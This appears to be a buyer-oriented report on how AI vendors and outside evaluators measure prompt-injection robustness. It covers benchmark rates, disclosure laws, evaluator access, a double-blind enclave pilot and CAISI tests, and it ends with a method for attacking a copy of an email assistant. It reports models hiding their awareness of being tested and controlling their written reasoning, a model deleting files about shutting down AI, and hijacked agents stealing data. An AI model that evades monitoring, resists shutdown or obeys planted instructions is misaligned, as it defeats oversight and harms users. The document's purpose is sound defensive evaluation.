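By July, Claude models were doing so well on Gray Swan's older benchmark that Anthropic retired it. The replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. For a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%.

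The 2.0% is an average of probabilities across the 28 scenarios. It can't be the share of scenarios that attackers broke, because one scenario in 28 would be 3.6%. The published average would be 2.0% whether attacks succeeded 56% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27, or 2% of the time in all 28.

The card also gives results for other companies' models on the same attacks, including 20.0% within 15 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested Claude without extra safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have had some, so the comparison may have been harsher on Claude. Anthropic also warned against comparing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest, because contestants had tailored some of the attacks to it.

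A good result on this benchmark did not guarantee a good result on other tests. Claude Mythos 5, a model related to Fable 5 but with looser restrictions on subjects such as hacking, scored 2.6%, close to Opus 5's score. But when professional attackers tested the models in a browser, with ten attempts per scenario and no safeguards, they hijacked Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios and Opus 5 in 11.

The browser test also produced the most widely repeated figure from the card. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported this under a headline suggesting that Opus 5 might have solved browser-based injection. The result is impressive, but it was measured on Opus 5 inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, with auto mode, a set of safeguards that combines the probes with a second classifier to block dangerous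 actions. The test also stopped at ten attempts. Even for the same attackers and the same product, zero out of 129 is consistent with a success rate of 2.3% on new scenarios.

Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". The Opus 5 card claims only that it is the most robust model in the Opus class. In two of the tests without safeguards, Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5 did better. Attackers broke Sonnet 5 in seven coding scenarios and nine browser scenarios, compared with 13 and 11 for Opus 5. Cherny was right about the benchmark, but a buyer who heard only his claim might have paid more for a model that was slightly easier to hijack at the buyer's own task.

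Fable 5.1's September card has the lowest benchmark figures so far. Anthropic reports attack success rates of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. These come from the enlarged benchmark, which has 37 scenarios, so the Opus 5 figure to compare with the 1.0% is 4.8%, not the 2.0% in Opus 5's own card. Most of the successful attacks involved operating a computer through its screen.

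Since November 9, Anthropic's customers have been able to buy Fable 5.2 instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as again one model with different safeguards. The 1.0% rate is for Fable 5.1, and a buyer can't assume that a successor will do at least as well. Opus 4.6, for example, did worse on Gray Swan's older benchmark with thinking on than with it off, the reverse of what Anthropic had seen in earlier models. To judge Fable 5.2, the boiler company should look for the model's rate within 15 attempts, check that the benchmark still has the same 37 scenarios, and see whether the same chart includes Fable 5.1.

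### What OpenAI and Google disclose

In February, VentureBeat compared what the three largest American vendors had published about their models of the time. It covered more than injection, but these are the parts that matter here:

| Did the vendor publish... | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Google, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rates for each surface? | Yes | No, only benchmark scores | No, only improvement over earlier models |
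| Rates for repeated attempts? | Yes, up to 200 | No | No |
| Results with and without safeguards? | Yes | No | No |
| Names or numbers of outside testers? | Gray Swan, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo | More than 400 people | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode |

OpenAI's scores came from two injection tests, Agent JSK and PlugInject. The 400 testers had spent more than 5,000 hours in total testing the original GPT-5. Google described Gemini 3 as its "most secure model yet" but published no absolute rates, so the improvement could be a fall from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%.

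These documents can't show which of the three models was hardest to hijack, because the only vendor with detailed rates measured them on its own models. It would also be a mistake to punish a vendor for disclosure. Anthropic's 78.6% led to worrying news coverage, which a rival could have avoided by not publishing a worse result.

VentureBeat's comparison predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and vendors often change what they publish from one model to the next. A company considering either model should ask its vendor the four questions in the table again. If the vendor answers with a single benchmark score, the company should ask for the rate after repeated attempts and for the surface that most resembles its own system. The boiler company's assistant reads email and calls tools, so the tool-use tests resemble it more closely than the coding or browsing tests do.

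### The vendor chooses the tests

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in-house, as it says in both cards. That gives it control over which attacks to try, when to stop and which results to lead with. These choices can affect how secure the models appear even if nobody falsifies anything.

The tests also change too quickly for a buyer to keep track. When Opus 4.5 launched in November 2025, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 63% within 100 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Three months later, Anthropic reported 16.5% for the same model and number of attempts, on a benchmark with the same name. In between, it had dropped the direct attacks and worked with Gray Swan to correct grading errors. In July it moved to the new benchmark, and in September it enlarged that benchmark and stopped reporting results for some older models. Anthropic gave sensible reasons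 for each change. But the headline figures fell from 63% to 21.7%, then 2.0%, then 1.0% partly because the tests changed and allowed fewer attempts, as well as because the models improved.

Cards can also change after publication. Within a week of releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected one of its benchmark scores and reworded a commitment, listing both edits in a changelog. It had promised sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. The revised card limited this to "frontier" models, which Anthropic said matched its original promise. Some results can also arrive after the card is published. Earlier cards included a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the newest model for rewards, but Anthropic released Opus 5 before setting up its bounty. A buyer should save a dated copy of any card it relies on.

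Vendors also interpret their own results. When Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced harmlessness training, the model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 at running two simulated influence campaigns. Both scores fell in the range for the company's higher tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic called the finding inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging a model it sells. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data about such thresholds and then decides by "vibes", although he thinks this produces good decisions most of the time. Injection rates depend less on this kind of judgement, since software can check whether a planted instruction led to a particular action.

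Anthropic has also used its models to help assess its models. VentureBeat reports that engineers short of time had Opus 4.6 debug the software that tested it. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could have interfered, but said it had seen no evidence of such intentions. For Opus 5, it used Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal records. According to Mythos 5's review, the draft was honest but understated how often the new model made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft. This improved the card, but it was closer to proofreading than to an independent check, because Anthropic supplied both the reviewer and the records.

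There are also reasons to take vendors' reports seriously. Anthropic published figures that make its own models look bad, including the 71 browser scenarios in which attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded. A vendor knows its model better than any outsider, and can give attackers advantages that would be hard to arrange elsewhere. Anthropic's adaptive tests, for example, let the attacker practise on the scenarios, so the results could overstate the risk as well as understate it.

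Outside tests are more credible partly because the vendor can't see them, but that also makes it harder for the vendor to explain unexpected results. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios of its older benchmark private. When thinking raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 from 14.8% to 21.7%, Anthropic couldn't read the scenarios or the model's answers to find out why. It reported the result and said it had not seen the same pattern in its other tests.

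### Models that recognise a test

A system card describes how a model behaves in tests, but models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently than they would in ordinary use. Emissions tests have the same problem with cars whose software detects the test bench. Testers can check the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which may include signs of detection such as a comment that the situation looks artificial.

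Opus 4.6 was about as likely as Opus 4.5 to reason about whether it was in training or a test. Anthropic found that this reasoning moderately affected the model's behaviour, mainly whether it went along with harmful requests. Anthropic concluded that the effect wasn't hiding important problems, because it had also examined the model's internal workings and monitored real use in pilot deployments.

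Before Opus 5, newer models had tended to voice such suspicions more and more often. Opus 5 voiced them less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Researchers who examined Opus 5's internals found cases in which it was aware of being graded and didn't mention it, so the decline isn't necessarily good news.

According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model that can leave a thought out of its reasoning when asked won't necessarily do so unasked, but testers can no longer take reasoning that shows no suspicion of a test as proof that the model believed the situation was real.

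All of this evidence comes from tests of the model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives people or helps with misuse. None of it shows that recognizing a test lowered the injection rates in the same cards, and the effect could go either way. A model that spots an artificial inbox might ignore a planted instruction that it would have obeyed in a real one, which would make the published rate too low. It might instead be careless because it thinks nothing is at stake, which would make the rate too high. In some tests, Opus 4.6 preferentially deleted files about shutting down AI systems. One explanation from Anthropic's study of the model's internal workings was that it believed the files were fake.

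The boiler company's practical worry is that test inboxes don't look like real ones. They tend to have a handful of tidy emails, one of which contains an attack. A real inbox has thousands of emails, most of them dull, and may go months without an attack.

### What the law makes vendors disclose

Vendors publish injection rates without being legally required to. The two main disclosure laws, in the European Union and California, were both in operation in late 2026, but they concern other information or other risks, and some of what they require goes only to regulators. In its September card, Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, among others.

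Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documents. The first describes how the vendor trained and tested the model, including its evaluation results. The vendor must give this set to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, but doesn't have to give it to customers. The second set is for "downstream providers", companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The boiler company would be one if it put its assistant into service in the EU.

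These documents must give downstream providers a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, input size and format, technical means of integration, and information about its training data. The list doesn't include attack success rates. A buyer could argue that susceptibility to injection is a limitation it needs to understand, but the vendor may withhold trade secrets. Vendors of free, open-source models don't have to prepare either set unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

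The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for vendors to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to answer a downstream provider's justified request for information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. This is probably the most useful provision for a buyer, because it gives them grounds to ask about prompt injection and a deadline for the answer. For the most powerful models, signatories also send the AI Office a detailed report on safety and security, but they publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code names four such risks (loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), and a hijacked inbox at a single company falls under none of them.

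The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine vendors up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Vendors of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of those risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

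Under SB 53, a single incident is "catastrophic" only if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through certain causes, such as a model helping with weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The theft of a hundred customer records is far below these thresholds.

| | What buyers can see | What goes to regulators |
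|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Integration documents for downstream providers; a public summary of training content | Technical documentation with evaluation results, on request |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Answers to justified requests; sometimes a summary of the safety report | Full safety and security reports on the most powerful models; reports of serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | The risk framework and a report with each new model, with redactions | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models |

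Under California's SB 53, developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The public has no right to request these reports, so buyers may never learn of an incident that the regulator knows about. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't cover a salesperson's exaggerated claim about prompt injection. For that, the boiler company would have to rely on its contract and on the ordinary law against misleading customers. It should get the claim in writing, along with the surface tested, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

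## What independent evaluators are allowed to see

A buyer that doesn't want to rely on the vendor's own report can look for outside tests. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own, METR measures how much models can do unaided, and the company Irregular tests hacking skill. Governments also have testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. But unless a model's weights are public, an evaluator needs the vendor's permission for any access beyond what an ordinary customer gets, and the vendor may also decide how much of the results other people can read.

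### Four kinds of access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, use a scale with three levels. Black-box evaluators can query the model and read basic documentation. Grey-box evaluators also get some internal details, such as the probabilities the model gives to each token, and may be able to train it further. White-box evaluators get everything, including the weights, the training data and the vendor's own findings. In practice an evaluator may have the documents without the weights, or the reverse, so a buyer may find it easier to think about four kinds of access separately:

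| Access | What the evaluator can work with | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | Answers, refusals and basic documentation | Which attacks get through the service that customers buy |
| API without safeguards | The same model with the vendor's filters switched off | Whether the model or a filter stopped an attack, and what happens if the filter fails |
| Internal documents | Training methods, threat models and unpublished test results | Weaknesses the vendor already knows about, and tests it never ran |
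| Weights | The model's numbers and its internal activity as it runs | Attacks computed from the model itself, and signs of things it doesn't write down |

Suppose an evaluator sends a malicious email to a model over the public API and the attack fails. The model may have ignored the planted instructions, or a classifier may have caught them first. A second test with the classifier switched off would help show which happened.

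In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators need more than the ability to query a model. In Hurel and colleagues' summary, evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, and they choose those inputs based on their own assumptions about how the model will fail. They may also misidentify the cause of what they see, because they don't know how the vendor designed the model. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted evaluators to have the model's weights and information about its training and filters.

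Zhan and colleagues needed models' internal numbers to compute their adaptive attacks, and researchers had to look inside Opus 5 to find its unspoken awareness of being graded. A tester with only a public API can't do either directly.

In a black-box test, an evaluator has no more access to the model's weights than an outside attacker does, and may have much less time. The evaluator may have two weeks, while attackers have as long as the model stays on sale. With the weights, an evaluator can find in days some of the attacks that outsiders would take months to discover. Even then, a clean result doesn't rule out a well-hidden backdoor.

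Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should also have access to the training run, because bad behaviour can appear partway through training and disappear from view before release. It wants them to see intermediate versions of the model, the training data and the developer's response to any warning signs. Apollo is concerned about models that scheme, but access to training data would also help anyone looking for poisoned documents.

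### Why vendors hold back

Vendors' most obvious worry is theft, because someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying and remove its refusals. Misuse is a related worry, since criminals would want access to a version without safeguards. Vendors also want to keep trade secrets, such as their training methods, from competitors.

Hurel and colleagues drew up a longer list of risks after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. An evaluator might expose material by accident, have a password stolen, or keep access after the job ends. Someone with permission to change the model might tamper with it. The protections they propose are mostly ordinary security practices, such as giving each evaluator only the access the test requires, for a limited time, and planning for a break-in.

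These dangers are real, and state-sponsored hackers would have good reason to target a small evaluator that held a leading vendor's weights. Vendors also have a less respectable reason to restrict access, because outsiders with less access find fewer embarrassing problems. AI companies took part in the RUSI workshops and Google supported the project, so the report's focus on the risks that evaluators create isn't surprising.

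Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards. The Code doesn't define "sufficient". *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) reported that outside assessments were mostly black-box.

Evaluators also have secrets, including their test prompts. If they send these prompts over the vendor's API, the vendor receives them as plain text and could later train on them, even by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluator lacks privacy, and that most work on access has considered only the vendor's side.

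### The double-blind pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google announced a pilot in which evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the usual arrangement to an exam in which a student may have seen the questions.

Google DeepMind had four partners. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026, ran one evaluation, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran another. MLCommons provided AVERI's prompts. OpenMined, also a nonprofit, wrote PySyft, the software that coordinated the process.

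The test took place inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which the chip uses to sign statements about itself. A signed statement from hardware about which software is running on it is called remote attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure, which for AVERI's evaluation went roughly like this:

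1. AVERI took prompts from AILuminate's reserve set. No model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.
2. The partners started an enclave on Google's cloud, using a single Nvidia H100 chip. Whoever starts an enclave can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side asked the enclave for an attestation and checked it. The enclave computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and the signed statement lists the fingerprints. Each side compares them with the ones it expects.
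4. Google sent in the weights and AVERI sent in the prompts, both over encrypted connections. Each side also submitted the code it wanted to run.
5. Each side reviewed the other's code and approved it. PySyft won't run anything until both have agreed.
6. The model answered the prompts inside the enclave. AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them.

The code in step 5 may contain trade secrets too, so PySyft lets each side black out parts of its own code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. These functions are elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none of them can send data out of the enclave. A reviewer can therefore approve code without reading all of it.

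The partners ended up with different views of the same test:

| | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Test prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Model's answers | No | Yes | No |
| Google's code for running the model | Yes | In part | No |
| Findings | A confidential report from AVERI | Yes | No |

MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* reports that AVERI gave Google some qualitative findings and small-scale numbers, but that the partners published only the method. As a result, nobody outside the pilot knows how safe the model turned out to be. AVERI took no payment. It refuses cash from the leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models from several, including Google DeepMind.

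The pilot showed that the procedure can work with assets that two organisations want to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial in 2024, in which Anthropic and the UK institute used only public material, including the obsolete model GPT-2. Trask and colleagues estimate the computing overhead at below 5%, based on earlier measurements of the chip, and say that the legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware. Larger models won't fit on one chip and would need several enclaves working together.

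### What the attestation proved

Before AVERI sent any prompts, the attestation gave it evidence that a genuine enclave was running the expected software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee was weaker than the design is meant to provide. Gemini relies on proprietary code that Google couldn't replace with public code in time, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or confine it to the agreed list. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code to confirm that the fingerprints match. Google's services both signed and checked the attestation.

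An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against them. Here, the cloud company was Google, which was also the vendor AVERI wanted to keep from seeing the prompts. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google somewhat, but much less than if it had sent the prompts over an ordinary API. Google would probably have had to steal the prompts deliberately, whereas prompts sent through an API can end up in training data because somebody forgot to delete a log.

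Even a perfect enclave would only keep the test secret. A model that has never seen the questions can't score well by memorising them, but the questions may still test for the wrong risk. AVERI's prompts asked for harmful content, and a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still follow instructions in a stranger's email. Secrecy also doesn't fix inaccurate grading or a small sample, and it makes badly written prompts harder for outsiders to spot.

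Vendors can also choose which model to submit. According to MINT Research, Meta tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4. A vendor could do something similar with a confidential test if it learned the score each time. Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights Google sent to the enclave were the ones its customers use. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes closing this last gap with secure hardware that also lets users verify that they are talking to a model that passed the audit.

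In the pilot, AVERI had only black-box access to the model: it submitted prompts and graded the answers. In principle, an evaluator could also submit code that examines the model's internals inside the enclave and releases only a summary. That would address more of Casper and colleagues' objections.

### A government test of GLM-5.2

Evaluators don't need a vendor's permission to test a model with public weights. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a test that is unusually close to the boiler company's problem.

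CAISI's private benchmark, HijackEval, tests a model in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar events and documents, some of which contain instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI started with 31 attacks found online, four malicious tasks and three hiding places (an email, a calendar event or a document). On practice scenarios, it identified the most effective attack for each combination of model, task and hiding place. It then used those attacks on new scenarios and counted how often the model did what the attacker wanted.

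None of the attacks in CAISI's test succeeded against GLM-5.2. This is a good result, but the attacks were public and static, so Z.ai could have trained against them. CAISI's description of the test also omits the number of scenarios, so readers can't work out how high the true attack success rate could be.

CAISI therefore also ran an adaptive test, in which a program searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI repeated the search five times, but it used only one malicious task, hidden in one place. It concluded that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" against hijacking than other open-weight models.

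The results for misuse were mixed. CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking and tried 30 public jailbreaks, then used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak, which tended to make its answers less detailed. With only 30 requests, one answer changes the refusal rate by more than three percentage points. The model refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did.

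CAISI checked its setup more carefully than many testers do. It used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appears to serve that version to customers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check nothing had gone wrong.

The comparison between countries is less convincing. In the security tests, CAISI reached the American models through cloud services, with the vendors' safeguards on. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without any added safeguards. CAISI reasoned that each model should run as customers would find it, and someone who downloads GLM-5.2 does get it without filters. But this compares a complete service with a model on its own, so it can't show whether the American models themselves are harder to hijack.

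How well CAISI's test applies to the boiler company depends on how the company would obtain GLM-5.2. If it runs a downloaded copy, CAISI tested a fair approximation of the model it would have. If it buys API access from Z.ai or a reseller, the service may include filters that CAISI never tested, or a different version of the model. CAISI warns that tests through those APIs might give different results, especially for security.

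### Twelve times more likely

An earlier CAISI evaluation, which NIST reported in September 2025, found that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

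A buyer can't tell from a ratio how often an agent gets hijacked. Rates of 12% against 1% and 96% against 8% both give a ratio of 12, but the boiler company would treat the two cases very differently. CAISI also used downloaded weights for DeepSeek, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so its figures don't describe DeepSeek's own API. Filters on DeepSeek's service might have narrowed a gap as wide as 94% to 8%, but the figures are still hard to dismiss because a buyer who hosted the model would not have those filters.

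Readers may also reasonably question CAISI's neutrality. NIST has since renamed it, and its mission, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes evaluating "adversary" systems and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. An organisation with those duties has a motive to find fault with Chinese models. That motive doesn't make its measurements wrong, and its praise for GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking suggests that it doesn't simply report what its government wants to hear. But HijackEval is private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

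### What a redacted report leaves out

Even an evaluator that gains access to a vendor may not be able to disclose what it finds. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the clearest recent example, although it concerned the pace of AI research rather than security.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent over eleven weeks estimating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

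The agreement let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, particularly for a company that worries about the speed of AI development, but keeping such information private also benefits a company with competitors.

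Readers therefore have METR's conclusion but can't check how METR reached it. This matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have interpreted the same data differently.

Public and private versions of a report can differ subtly. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence wasn't false, but it left out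 most of the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A security report could lose just as much information. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model usually obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations, and the vendor removes the details from the report because attackers could use them. The boiler company might read that the model has a "moderate" weakness to prompt injection and have no way of knowing that its email assistant would be safer if it couldn't open invitations.

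METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. A buyer should look for a statement of this kind in any outside evaluation. It can be reassuring. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

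Vendors can also limit an evaluation before it begins. In the summer of 2026, METR investigated the role of OpenAI's agents in a break-in at Hugging Face. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But according to MINT Research, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, which a customer of the next model might have wanted to know.

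### What reaches a buyer

Of these evaluations, only CAISI's tests gave buyers a published measure of how well a particular model resists attack.

| Evaluation | What the public got | Time from the model's release |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hijacking and jailbreak results | 31 days |
| UK institute and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Results on the model's ability to attack others | 7 days |
| AVERI, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | A description of the method, with no scores | About 13 months |
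| METR, Anthropic | Conclusions about the pace of research, without most of the key evidence | Not about one model |

CAISI (2026) finished testing GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published the results on July 17. Faster reports tend to cover less. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. It reports that Kimi K3 got as far as step 17 of 32, on average, in a simulated attack on a corporate network, and that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The boiler company would learn from this that a hijacked Kimi K3 could do some damage, but not how easily a stranger could hijack it.

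The centre's reports also lean towards Chinese models. NIST's list of its publications from the past year or so includes reports on models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, with American models included mainly for comparison. Prospective buyers of the latest Claude, GPT or Gemini model will find outside security results mostly in the vendor's system card, where the vendor decides what to include, or in tests that outsiders ran over the public API. Federal agencies may get more help, because CAISI has agreed to support evaluations when the US government buys AI for its USAi programme.

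The boiler company can ask its vendor for the full report of any outside evaluation the system card mentions, and offer to sign a confidentiality agreement. Besides the usual questions about versions and safeguards, it should ask what the evaluator could see and whether the vendor could remove findings. Even a complete report may soon be out of date. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, four weeks after CAISI published its results for GLM-5.2. A company running its own copy of GLM-5.2 could still use those results, but one that had switched to GLM-5.3 would need new tests.

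## What a buyer can test over an API

Outside evaluators don't have the boiler company's instructions, customer records and permissions, so they can't test its assistant. The company can test the assistant itself with the API access it already pays for, and can also check whether the model answering its emails is the one it chose.

### Attacking a copy of the assistant

The company should work in this order:

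1. State the threat model. The attacker is a stranger who can send email but has no password, wants customer records, and may have practised on the same vendor's model. An attack succeeds if any customer's data reaches anyone else, or if a record changes without the customer asking.
2. Build a copy. It needs the same model version, settings, instructions, tools and permissions as the real assistant, but with invented customers and a mail server that delivers nothing. A few thousand dull emails will make the inbox look more like a real one.
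3. Plant attacks. Public collections are a cheap start, but the company should also write emails that fit its own routines, such as a supplier asking to update a delivery address. It should hide some attacks in attachments and old correspondence, and rewrite the ones that fail. Genuine emails belong in the test too, to show whether the assistant still does its job.
4. Record what the assistant does as well as what it writes. Software around the model can log every search, changed record and outgoing message.
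5. Run the test again after every change.

The fourth step matters because an assistant can write "I can't share that" after it has already forwarded the file, or write something alarming and do nothing. If each invented customer has a unique phone number, a simple program can search outgoing messages for numbers sent to the wrong person, so most cases won't need a judge model. Anthropic similarly uses a program to check whether injections succeed in its browser tests. The log should include actions that the permissions blocked, because the model still followed the attacker's orders when it tried them.

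A change can be a new model version, an edited instruction, an extra tool or a new API default that the buyer didn't choose. Gray Swan ran some tests for Anthropic's earlier system cards with thinking supposed to be off. But Anthropic had changed an API default so that newer models used thinking unless it was explicitly disabled, and the published results were mislabeled. A buyer should set every option explicitly and save the settings with the results.

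### How many attacks to send

Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time on the current version of the assistant, and the company wants to know whether an update raises this to 5%. Using the invented figures from earlier, that increase would raise the expected yearly loss from £200,000 to £500,000.

The company has to choose how often it will tolerate each kind of mistake. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. A test with 80% power notices a real rise of the stated size four times out of five. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed on each version is roughly

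n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 2% and 5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 trials per version. Slightly more exact methods give about 590, so the company needs about 1,180 trials in all. With only 200 per version, it would detect the rise a little over a third of the time.

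Small differences in attack success rate take many trials to detect. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800 trials per version, while telling 2% from 10% takes about 135. If none of the 590 attacks works on a version, the upper bound on the success rate for that kind of attack is about 0.5%, by the rule of three.

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but results for variations on the same trick tend to be correlated. Suppose the 590 emails are 59 tricks with ten variations each, and results within each trick have a correlation of 0.3. The sample then has to be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, or nearly 2,200 emails per version. Inventing new tricks is therefore a better use of the tester's time than rewording old ones. Sending the same emails to both versions also helps, because an email that fails against one will often fail against the other.

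A company that repeats the test every month should expect a false alarm about once every 20 months. It can run a second batch before complaining to the vendor.

### Cost and permission

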